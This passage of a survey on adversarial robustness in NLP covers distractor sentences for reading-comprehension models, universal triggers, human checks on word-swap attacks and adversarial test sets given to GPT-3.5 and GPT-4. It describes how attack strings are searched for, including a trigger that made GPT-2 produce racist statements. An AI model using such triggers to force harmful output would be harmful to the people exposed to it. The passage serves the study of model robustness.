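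Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, point out that most answers in SQuAD are in a sentence whose structure resembles the question. Training and the standard test therefore rarely penalise a model for choosing the sentence most similar to the question.

### Three variants

AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the model.

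AddAny ignores grammar and searches for any string of ten words that makes the model fail. It begins with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 more common words and every word in the question, and keeps whichever most lowers the model's expected F1 score. The attacker needs the probability the model gives to every possible answer to calculate this score. The search stops once the model's top answer has no word in common with the correct one. If three passes fail, it starts four more random strings and works on all five together, which can take thousands of queries per question. The resulting strings are gibberish and contain many words from the question.

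AddCommon is the same search without the question words. Jia and Liang included it to test whether text that doesn't resemble the question can distract a model.

They developed the attacks on two neural networks, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single model and as an ensemble of several copies. The scores are F1 on 1,000 questions.

| Attack | Access needed | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble |
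|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | None | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | Answers | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | Answer probabilities | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | Answer probabilities | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

AddAny reduced the four systems' average score to 6.7. AddCommon reduced it only to 46.1, so the question words account for much of AddAny's effect, but even ten common words chosen without regard to the question lowered the average by about 30 points.

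Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve published systems that they had not used while designing it. Across all sixteen systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Under AddOneSent, which does not use the model, it fell to 46.6. A system's original score was a poor predictor of its score under attack. The ReasoNet ensemble had the highest original score, 81.1, but dropped to 39.4 under AddSent. The single version of Mnemonic Reader fell from 78.5 to 46.6, the highest score of the sixteen under that attack. Jia and Liang suggest that its design helps it connect distant parts of a passage and so find all the evidence for the correct answer.

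The four main systems answered some questions exactly right before the attack and wrong after it. In 96.6% of these cases, the system took its wrong answer from the added sentence. The added sentence was therefore misleading the systems, and they were not simply confused by a longer passage.

The BiDAF ensemble resisted AddSent more often when the original passage repeated the question's wording, as one would expect of a model that compares wording. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. It also resisted more often when the question was short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, and in a short question that may remove most of the resemblance the attack depends on.

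### The human test

The same sentences misled people much less, so the errors do count against the models. Jia and Liang had three crowd workers answer each question by copying words from the passage, and took the majority answer. Human F1 fell 3.4 points, from 92.6 on the original passages to 89.2 with AddOneSent, while the sixteen systems lost about 29 points.

AddSent reduced human F1 further, to 79.5, mostly because the attack keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, so it can succeed if just one group of readers is careless. When people went from right to wrong under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

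Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures. In one, the added sentence could pass for a real answer because the program had changed "Muslim" to "Islamic". In seven others, the added sentence had small grammatical mistakes, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." They also read 100 of AddAny's strings, which are meaningless, and found none that contradicted the correct answer. The evidence that the attack preserves the answer is therefore better than for most synonym attacks, although they didn't test AddAny on outside readers because it needs too many queries to run against people.

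### Which question words the model ignored

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, looked inside a model to see which distractors would work. They used a method called integrated gradients to measure how much each question word contributes to the model's answer. It starts from an empty question, with the passage left in place, and moves gradually towards the full question, adding up the gradients on the way:

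IG_*i* = (*x*_*i* − *x*′_*i*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*_*i* dα.

*F* is the probability of the answer, *x* and *x*′ are the numerical representations of the question and the empty question, and α runs from 0 to 1. The words' contributions add up to the answer's probability with the full question minus its probability with the empty one.

On a SQuAD system with an F1 of 84.6, the method showed that the model often gave almost no weight to words a reader would consider essential. In "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?", the word "Super" contributed little to the model's answer, so a distractor about "Champ Bowl XXV" fooled it. But in a question about where the state of Victoria ranks in Australia, "Australia" contributed a lot, and a distractor about New Zealand did not fool the model.

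Mudrakarta and colleagues checked this pattern on 1,000 pairs of a question and an AddSent sentence, 508 of which fooled the model. The attack succeeded 37% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the model relied on, and 60% of the time otherwise. The difference suggests that a model's reliance on particular words partly determines which distractors work, but that many other factors matter too.

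An attacker could use this to keep those important words unchanged. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", adding the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" failed, while "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" succeeded. The researchers give five examples of failed attacks repaired this way but no overall success rate. In three of the five, they also moved the sentence to the front of the passage, so the new wording may not be the only reason those attacks succeeded.

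Their tests on other kinds of question answering found extreme overstability. A network that answers questions about images kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from every question. It correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical some white bricks were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. The same network was also oversensitive. It answered 61.1% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 19% correctly with every one of three harmless openings, such as "in not a lot of words". With three openings made of words that the network gave little weight, such as "tell me", the corresponding figure was 46.9%.

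### Transfer between models

AddSent's sentences exploit a weakness that many systems shared, so they should also work on models other than the one they were chosen to fool. Jia and Liang tested every pairing of their four main systems. Sentences chosen against one system reduced the others to an average F1 of 36.1, not far above the 31.3 that resulted when AddSent queried each target directly. AddOneSent's randomly chosen sentences reduced F1 only to 43.4, which suggests that a sentence that fools one model is more likely than average to fool another.

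AddAny's strings transferred much less well. Other systems still scored 51.0 on average, compared with 6.7 for the system attacked directly. The exception was the single BiDAF model, which fell to 25.0 on strings built against the BiDAF ensemble. Like the synonym searches, AddAny tailors its words to one model. It still lowered the other systems' scores by about 25 points, presumably because the strings contain many words from the question.

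AddSent's sentences are thus better suited to a fixed test set, which researchers can later give to a model that the attack has never queried. But all four systems were networks from the same period trained on the same questions, so transfer among them may not predict transfer to a model trained quite differently.

### Retraining on distractors

Jia and Liang also trained BiDAF on passages with distractor sentences. They generated these sentences with steps 1 to 3 and left out the crowd workers to save money. The retrained model's score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary passages fell slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1.

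They then made two small changes to the attack, putting the distractor at the front of the passage instead of the end and using new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The retrained model scored 39.2 against this version, only slightly better than the 34.3 scored by a model trained without distractors. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a list of familiar fake answers. Both rules work well against AddSent without requiring the model to compare the added sentence with the question.

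Wang and Bansal measured how much each shortcut contributed. They repeated the experiment with a stronger model, which ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard at the time, and tried more varied training data. Their version, AddSentDiverse, can place the distractor anywhere in the passage and uses a random answer of the right type from the training set as the fake answer. The table gives F1 scores.

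| Training data | No attack | Distractor at end (AddSent) | At front | Random position | At front, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Moving the distractor to the front lowered the score of a model trained on AddSent by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another five. The model's main shortcut was therefore the distractor's position. A model trained with distractors only at the front had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.81 when they appeared there and 60.22 when they appeared at the end.

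Varied training removed both shortcuts, and the model then did about equally well on all four attacks. Wang and Bansal also gave it markers for synonyms and antonyms, which raised its score under AddSent to 78.91. Most of the remaining errors were on questions it had got wrong without any distractor, though in a third of the errors it still took its answer from the added sentence. This result is much better than any achieved by retraining against synonym swaps. However, AddSent's recipe produced every distractor in the tests, so it is unclear whether the model had learned to read more closely or had learned a broader version of the same pattern.

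Evidence from classifiers suggests that robustness to one kind of attack doesn't carry over to a very different kind. In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attack classifiers by inserting modifiers, such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people". This cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 92.0% to 16.4% and made the successful texts about 34 words longer. On textual entailment, they retrained a model on 80,000 of TextFooler's altered texts, but its accuracy under the insertion attack rose only from 23.8% to 24.1%. Training on the insertions raised accuracy against TextFooler only from 2.9% to 3.1%. They also attacked a film-review classifier that had certificates, which are proofs that no permitted word substitution would change certain answers. Insertions cut its accuracy from 79.3% to 6.6%, lower than that of an ordinary network under the same attack.

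### Pre-trained models

Models trained on large amounts of ordinary text before SQuAD did somewhat better. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT and two of its successors on SQuAD, then tested them with added sentences built much like AddOneSent's. F1 fell from 88.4 to 63.8 for BERT, from 91.5 to 70.5 for RoBERTa and from 91.5 to 68.6 for SpanBERT. These losses of 21 to 25 points are a little smaller than the 29 points the 2017 systems lost under AddOneSent, though the added sentences were different.

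They also trained the models on a later version of SQuAD, which includes questions that the passage seems to answer but doesn't. Such questions ought to teach a model to notice the kind of mismatch that a distractor contains. RoBERTa's score under attack fell to 58.0, but many of its errors now came from labeling answerable questions unanswerable. The attack changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 8.0% of all questions, compared with 24.5% without the extra training, while on another 20.5% the model switched from the right answer to "unanswerable". When Tran and colleagues removed that option, RoBERTa scored 75.1, nearly five points better than the version trained on the original SQuAD.

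The model seems to have often identified the distractor as a false answer but then failed to go back to the true one. On this evidence, overstability comes partly from the training questions, and a model's score under attack also depends on which answers it is allowed to give.

### One string for many inputs

The attacks described so far build a new text for every input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a trigger, a short string that misleads a model when added to almost any input. If *t* is an input, *a* the trigger, *f* the model and *ỹ* the wrong answer that the attacker wants, the search looks for

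the *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*a*; *t*)) over many inputs *t*,

where *L* is the loss measured against the wrong answer. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and puts it in front of a batch of texts. It uses HotFlip's gradient estimate, averaged over the batch, to choose better words, and repeats this until the string settles. Finding a trigger takes white-box access, but afterwards anyone can paste it into a text without querying the model.

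The attack on sentiment analysis excluded words that express an opinion, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would be trivial. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced an LSTM's accuracy on positive film-review sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced its accuracy on negative ones from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy on positive sentences falling from 46% with one word to 13% with ten.

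On SQuAD, each trigger contains a planted answer fixed in advance, and the search chooses the words around it. One trigger, "why how because to kill american people", is meant to make the model answer any "why" question with "to kill american people". An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer matched the planted one exactly. The table gives success rates in percent, first on the BiDAF model used for the search and then on three models not used in the search.

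| Question type | Planted answer | Planted answer alone, BiDAF | Full trigger, BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | to kill american people | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | donald trump | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | january 2014 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | new york | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

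The words around the planted answer clearly matter, and they still work with other planted answers. With "jeff dean" in place of "donald trump", the "who" trigger succeeded on 40.8% of questions. Transfer to other models was uneven. The 72% success rate on "why" questions in Wallace and colleagues' abstract comes from the version with ELMo (word representations that depend on context), after they had queried that model to choose which words to remove from the trigger. The figure is therefore partly an adaptive result, and it is based on only 155 questions.

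To explain the triggers, they cut every question down to its question word. When BiDAF saw only "who?", "when?" or "where?", it gave the planted answer every time, and for "why?" it did so 96.0% of the time. The model picked a phrase of the right type whose surrounding words suggested an answer, and the rest of the question sometimes prevented it from choosing the planted one. Strings assembled from words that often appear near answers of the right type, such as "because", did only slightly better than the planted answer alone, so simple word associations explain less of the triggers' success.

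*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later project built on this method, attributes the nonsensical wording to a search that updates each word separately. Wallace and colleagues ran no test with human readers, but it's hard to see how "zoning tapping fiennes" could turn a favourable review into a hostile one. A reader would notice the string, though, so it is more useful for finding out what a model relies on than for deceiving people.

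Only the loss is specific to the task, so the same search can also look for triggers that produce harmful text. Wallace and colleagues ran it on GPT-2, a 2019 language model without alignment training, with racist statements as the target. The search found a nonsensical trigger of six tokens (words or pieces of words). They labelled 100 texts that GPT-2 generated from this trigger and found an explicitly racist statement in 63 of them. With a version of GPT-2 three times as large, which the search had not used, the same trigger led to such statements in 58 of 100 texts.

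## Human checks: does the altered text still mean the same?

The success rate of a word-swap attack can include cases where the swap changed the correct answer as well as the model's. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TextFooler's attack on BERT. The original review called a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT correctly labelled it negative. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT labelled the new version positive with 99.8% confidence. Many readers would probably also consider the new version positive.

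Some researchers ask people whether they would give the altered text the same label as the original, and others ask whether the two texts mean the same thing. Keeping the meaning is the stricter standard. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is not what the reviewer meant but still reads as praise. Much of the disagreement about these attacks arises because researchers asked different questions.

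### The attackers' own checks

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with their originals, rating each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which the researchers describe as a small difference, although the midpoint of the scale is 2.5. They do not report how often the volunteers agreed with the labels of unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7% disagreement came from the alterations.

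Jin and colleagues had two judges per task assess 100 film-review sentences altered to fool an LSTM and 100 entailment pairs altered to fool BERT. The labels for original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on reviews and 85% on entailment. Grammar ratings, on a five-point scale, fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 on reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 on entailment. Similarity averaged 0.91 and 0.86, with "similar" scored as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. In one of the failures they list, the premise is about a kid running in a red hat, and the attack changes "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" in the hypothesis. The hypothesis no longer follows from the premise, so a model that changes its answer to neutral is right.

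Other attack papers report broadly similar figures. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports 94% for IMDB reviews and 91% for entailment, with three raters per text. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports 77% for news stories and 84% for entailment.

These numbers are easier to interpret when people also judge unaltered texts. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people labelled altered IMDB reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) describes an attack that inserts grammatical mistakes. Two of the researchers judged the altered texts and kept the same label for 87.5% of entailment pairs, compared with around 92% agreement in the original annotation.

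In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people kept the same sentiment label after a synonym was swapped in for 85% of ordinary sentences, but for only 71% of the sentences that a search had found to be vulnerable. A search for a model's weak spots may therefore also favour sentences where the choice of word matters to people.

### Asking whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers the original and altered texts, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They object to asking how "similar" two texts are, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. For each attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 successful examples. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic algorithm, both well below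 4 ("agree"), the minimum the researchers proposed.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. TextFooler accepts a replacement word if its vector is similar enough to the original word's, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues report a minimum similarity of 0.7, while Morris and colleagues report 0.5. After asking people to rate word pairs, Morris and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.9. They set the minimum similarity for whole passages at 0.98, the level at which raters on average agreed that the meaning survived, and added an automatic grammar checker. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

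| Data | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop. On short film reviews, removing it raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the passage threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%. Looser limits also explain TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic search had a slightly higher success rate, at 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against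 10.6% under the stricter ones.

Poor examples could also affect retraining, because a text whose meaning has changed may carry the wrong label. Adding 7,382 of TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding 825 from TFAdjusted raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack on average over five training runs. Jin and colleagues had reported a gain from such training, but Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin's team may have trained only one model and seen an improvement by chance.

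Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because a strict similarity threshold also rejects good replacements. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) shows this with the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses. The encoder gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty", so any threshold strict enough to reject "bad" also rejects "tasty".

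Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler with its usual kind of automatic similarity check and had people judge the results. Five annotators fluent in English rated 100 successful examples per dataset on a four-point scale, and examples averaging at least 2.5 counted as similar in meaning. Counting only those examples as successes reduced the success rate against RoBERTa from 96.4% to 41.5% on short film reviews and from 90.5% to 7.2% on Yelp, where the annotators rejected about 92 of the 100 texts.

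They then replaced TextFooler's encoder with one they had built from seven classifiers trained on labelled data. On short film reviews, the attack's raw success rate against RoBERTa fell to 89.0%, but its success rate counting only texts that the annotators accepted rose to 61.4%. TFAdjusted's low success rates must therefore be partly due to valid texts that it never tried. However, the annotators' standard was fairly lenient. They were asked whether the texts had "similar meaning", the wording that Morris and colleagues criticise, and were told to ignore grammatical inconsistencies.

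Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give the harshest estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They combined human ratings of individual word substitutions from four attacks on BERT with a probabilistic analysis, and found that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. Judging each word separately sets a very demanding standard when an attack changes many words. If people accepted 60% of substitutions, each independently of the others, a text with three substitutions would have a 22% chance of containing no bad one, and a text with nine would have a 1% chance. But one bad substitution often doesn't change the text's correct label.

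### When the meaning changes but the label doesn't

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports a study in which 378 participants labelled altered reviews without seeing the originals. In a separate part, they rated from 1 to 4 how well an altered text preserved the original's meaning. They also guessed whether each text was written by a person or had been altered by a computer. All the attacks had fooled DistilBERT.

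| Attack | Search or source of words | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | Evolutionary | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| Faster genetic algorithm | Evolutionary | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
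| IGA | Evolutionary | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| PWWS | Greedy | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Greedy | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Unaltered texts | | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

TextFooler's texts scored poorly on preserving meaning, but people labelled them almost as accurately as unaltered ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This largely reconciles Jin and colleagues' favourable figures with Morris and colleagues' unfavourable ones. In sentiment analysis, whether the model made an error depends on the label, so more of TextFooler's successes are valid than its meaning ratings suggest. That doesn't hold for BAE and CLARE, which take their replacements from a model that predicts hidden words, because people labelled their texts only slightly more accurately than chance.

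The paper attributes the participants' 28.1% disagreement with the labels to the alterations. However, the participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points. The sample also may not represent the attacks' usual output, because the researchers chose texts of at most 50 words and tried to spread them evenly over different shares of changed words, up to 40%. Changing more words did not make the participants' labels less accurate, but it did make the texts less clear and more suspicious.

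Suspicion matters to someone who wants a person to believe a fake article or a phishing email, but it doesn't affect whether the classifier was wrong. Automatic checks are a poor substitute for human judgments of grammar as well as meaning. Participants said 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, while a grammar checker found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

### Filtering examples for AdvGLUE

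Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied human checks on a larger scale to build a fixed test set, AdvGLUE. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, including sentiment analysis and entailment. They ran word-level and sentence-level attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, then filtered the results:

1. An altered text had to fool all three models, not just the one it was built against.
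2. A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, the researchers kept the texts that an automatic measure scored as most similar to the originals.
3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining text. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original. To qualify, workers had to get at least 85% of a set of practice examples right.

On film-review sentences, TextFooler's success rate was 95.4% before filtering and 9.0% afterwards. Across all the tasks, filtering removed around 90% of the generated examples. According to the paper's breakdown, automatic steps removed most of these, although its abstract describes them as texts that changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The automatic steps rejected around 60% to 80% of the generated examples because they didn't fool the other models or changed too many words. Annotators then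 rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the remaining texts, failing to agree on about 30% to 40% and giving another 20% to 30% a new label.

Even that range may overstate the problem in the attacks' raw output. When an edit really changes a text's correct label, competent models will all tend to change their answers, so requiring an example to fool three models probably favours invalid ones. But the researchers had removed the most heavily altered texts before the workers saw any, which may have had the opposite effect.

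Agreement among the workers also varied by attack. Wang and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Before filtering, kappa was 0.20 for film-review sentences altered by TextFooler and 0.50 for those altered by TextBugger, probably because TextBugger relies on misspellings, which people can usually still understand. Wang and colleagues conclude that many unfiltered examples have unreliable labels, and that testing on them makes models seem less robust than they are.

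### Correcting a success rate

Take the invented classifier from earlier, on which an attack turned 720 of 900 correct answers into errors, a success rate of 80%. Suppose that people now read 100 of the 720 altered reviews and give 60 of them the original label. The corrected rate is

80% × 60/100 = 48%.

By this estimate, 432 of the 900 initially correct answers became real errors. The other 288 altered reviews are invalid, but the classifier may still be vulnerable to valid attacks on those reviews. The search stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed, and might have found a valid alteration if it had continued. Herel and colleagues' result with the new encoder suggests that this happens often.

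A control group of unaltered reviews would change the estimate again. If people disagreed with the labels of 10 out of 100 unaltered reviews, some of the 40 rejections would reflect ordinary disagreement. Comparing the 60 accepted reviews with 90 instead of 100 gives a corrected rate of about 53%.

Researchers who design attacks can fairly reply that such corrections depend on the raters and the threshold. When Morris and colleagues had ten workers rate the same pair, only about five on average chose the most common of the five answers. They proposed the minimum rating of 4 themselves, and they accept that some attacks need looser limits. The right standard depends on what the attacker needs the text to do. Someone sharing a pirated document, for example, can alter it to escape a filter, and readers won't mind odd wording as long as they can follow the content. But to show that a sentiment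 classifier is wrong, the attacker must at least leave the text's correct label unchanged.

### Models that read as people do

Human checks matter even more for aligned models, because the share of invalid successes should grow as a model gets better at reading. A model that answered exactly as the participants in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* did would score 88.8% on the unaltered texts and 55.4% on BAE's. A researcher who trusted the original labels would report that BAE had cut the model's accuracy by 33 points, even though the model had read every text as people do. The drop on TextFooler's texts would be only three points.

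An adaptive attack on a model that always answered as people do could succeed only with a text that changed people's answers too, so every success would be invalid. A correction measured on BERT therefore can't simply be applied to a better model. If 60% of the successes against BERT were valid, the share against an aligned model could be much lower.

The limits on the attack also affect what a low success rate means. TFAdjusted succeeded on only 10.6% of short film reviews against BERT, so a similar figure for an aligned model under the same limits wouldn't show any advantage over a trained classifier. A low success rate for an attack with loose limits would be stronger evidence that the aligned model is resistant, because invalid texts could only have raised that rate.

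## Fixed adversarial test sets given to aligned models

Testing an aligned model takes the least computation when researchers reuse adversarial examples that fooled other models. They put each altered text in a prompt that describes the task and count the correct answers. A fixed set needs only one query per text, while a new search can need thousands. Researchers can also give the same set to later models. But without a new search, the test measures only whether the old attacks transfer to the aligned model. A high score shows that the model shares few of the older models' faults, but it may have others.

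Most of these tests use AdvGLUE, which Wang and colleagues built with 14 attack methods and filtered with human checks. It covers sentiment analysis, using film-review sentences, but not question answering or document classification. Its other tasks are to judge whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE).

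### ChatGPT in February 2023

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) used AdvGLUE's development set, 576 texts with public answers, to test the version of ChatGPT available on 13 February 2023. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the film-review sentences wrong, 18.0% of QQP, 32.2% of MNLI, 34.5% of QNLI and 24.7% of RTE. It made fewer errors on every task than any of the nine other models.

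The figures that the paper calls attack success rates are error rates over the full test set. Each one matches a whole number of errors out of the full set, such as 59 of the 148 film-review sentences. The paper gives no scores for the unaltered texts, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with the attack. Two of the other models, GPT-J and BLOOM, had identical error rates on all five tasks. This would happen if both gave the same fixed answer to every question, in which case they would fail just as often on the unaltered texts.

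Some of the listed errors are also debatable. One QNLI example pairs a question about the minimum requirement for teaching in Canada with the statement that most provinces require a second bachelor's degree. The attack added only a meaningless user name, "@KMcYo0". ChatGPT judged that the statement answers the question, which counts as an error, though many readers would probably agree with ChatGPT.

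### A trained classifier and two aligned models on the same set

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's test set, whose answers are not public, and on the original versions of the same texts. It therefore includes the clean scores that the ChatGPT study lacks. It also compares the two models with the best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard at the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the clean texts and then on the altered ones. The GPT scores are for the simplest of three prompts.

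| Task | Leaderboard model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.0 to 59.1 | 84.2 to 62.6 | 87.4 to 69.9 |
| QQP | 89.0 to 69.7 | 85.4 to 82.0 | 91.9 to 92.2 |
| MNLI | 91.8 to 64.0 | 68.1 to 57.7 | 83.0 to 70.0 |
| MNLI, other genres | 91.7 to 57.9 | 72.9 to 53.0 | 81.2 to 68.0 |
| QNLI | 95.8 to 64.0 | 78.3 to 67.0 | 87.8 to 80.2 |
| RTE | 91.7 to 79.9 | 85.9 to 81.9 | 94.4 to 88.8 |
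| Average | 92.7 to 65.8 | 79.1 to 67.4 | 87.6 to 78.2 |
| Average drop, in points | 26.9 | 11.8 | 9.4 |

GPT-3.5 was only 1.6 points more accurate than the leaderboard model on altered texts, but it lost less than half as many points to the alterations. Their scores on altered texts were close because GPT-3.5 was 13.5 points less accurate on clean text. GPT-4 did better on both measures, although it too was less accurate than the leaderboard model on clean text.

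Someone choosing a system to classify texts that may be under attack should look at the score on altered texts. A researcher who wants to know how many errors the alterations caused needs the drop in score. However, the drop can make a weak model look better than it is, since a model that guesses at random scores about the same on original and altered texts.

The leaderboard model also faced a harder test in one respect, because AdvGLUE's examples had to fool BERT and RoBERTa models. The best leaderboard entries were probably closely related to those models, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less so. Part of the difference between 26.9 and 9.4 points could therefore come from the examples transferring poorly to the GPT models, just as reviews altered to fool an LSTM had little effect on BERT.

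The measured drop also depends on which clean texts are used for comparison. In another *DecodingTrust* experiment, GPT-4 correctly classified 94.4% of ordinary film-review sentences, compared with 87.4% of the original, unaltered sentences from AdvGLUE. The prompts may have differed, but the AdvGLUE originals may also be harder, because an attack is more likely to succeed on a sentence that was already a close call. Measured against ordinary sentences, GPT-4's drop on sentiment would be 24.5 points instead of 17.5.

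Aligned models can also fail by giving an answer that isn't among the options. GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that a sentence was jumbled, and GPT-4 sometimes called a review neutral when the prompt allowed only positive or negative. One prompt told the models to ignore typos and synonym substitutions. It barely changed GPT-4's average on altered texts, but GPT-3.5's average fell to 64.1%, and GPT-3.5 gave answers outside the options 9.8% of the time, up from 2.1%.

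### Examples built against aligned models

*DecodingTrust* introduced a second set, AdvGLUE++, to reduce the dependence on BERT's faults. Its examples come from five word-level attacks on three open aligned models: Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. These models generate text, so the attacks used the probability that the model assigned to each possible label given the prompt. *DecodingTrust* then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the examples.

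GPT-4's average accuracy was 55.6% on the examples built against Alpaca, 59.0% on those built against Vicuna and 63.3% on those built against StableVicuna, all well below its 78.2% on AdvGLUE. GPT-3.5 scored between 49.2% and 59.7%. *DecodingTrust* concludes that both models are still vulnerable to strong attacks.

The results for individual tasks make that conclusion less secure. On sentiment analysis, GPT-4 scored 77.2%, 84.6% and 78.6% on AdvGLUE++, compared with 69.9% on AdvGLUE. The low averages come from the other tasks. On the QQP examples built against Alpaca, GPT-4 scored 23.1% and GPT-3.5 scored 24.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. To score so far below chance, both models must be disagreeing with the labels systematically. One likely reason is that a poor synonym in one of two matching questions can change its meaning, making "not equivalent" the correct answer. AdvGLUE++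 appears not to have had human checks like AdvGLUE's, which would have removed many such pairs.

The clean control is also weaker, because *DecodingTrust* seems to have measured the drops from AdvGLUE's original examples instead of the originals of the new examples. Adding each reported drop to the corresponding score gives GPT-4 a clean average of 87.6% in all three cases, the same as for AdvGLUE. The sentiment scores are the most useful part of this experiment for the task reading, and they suggest that word swaps chosen to fool small aligned models transferred only modestly to GPT-4.

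### Altering the instruction

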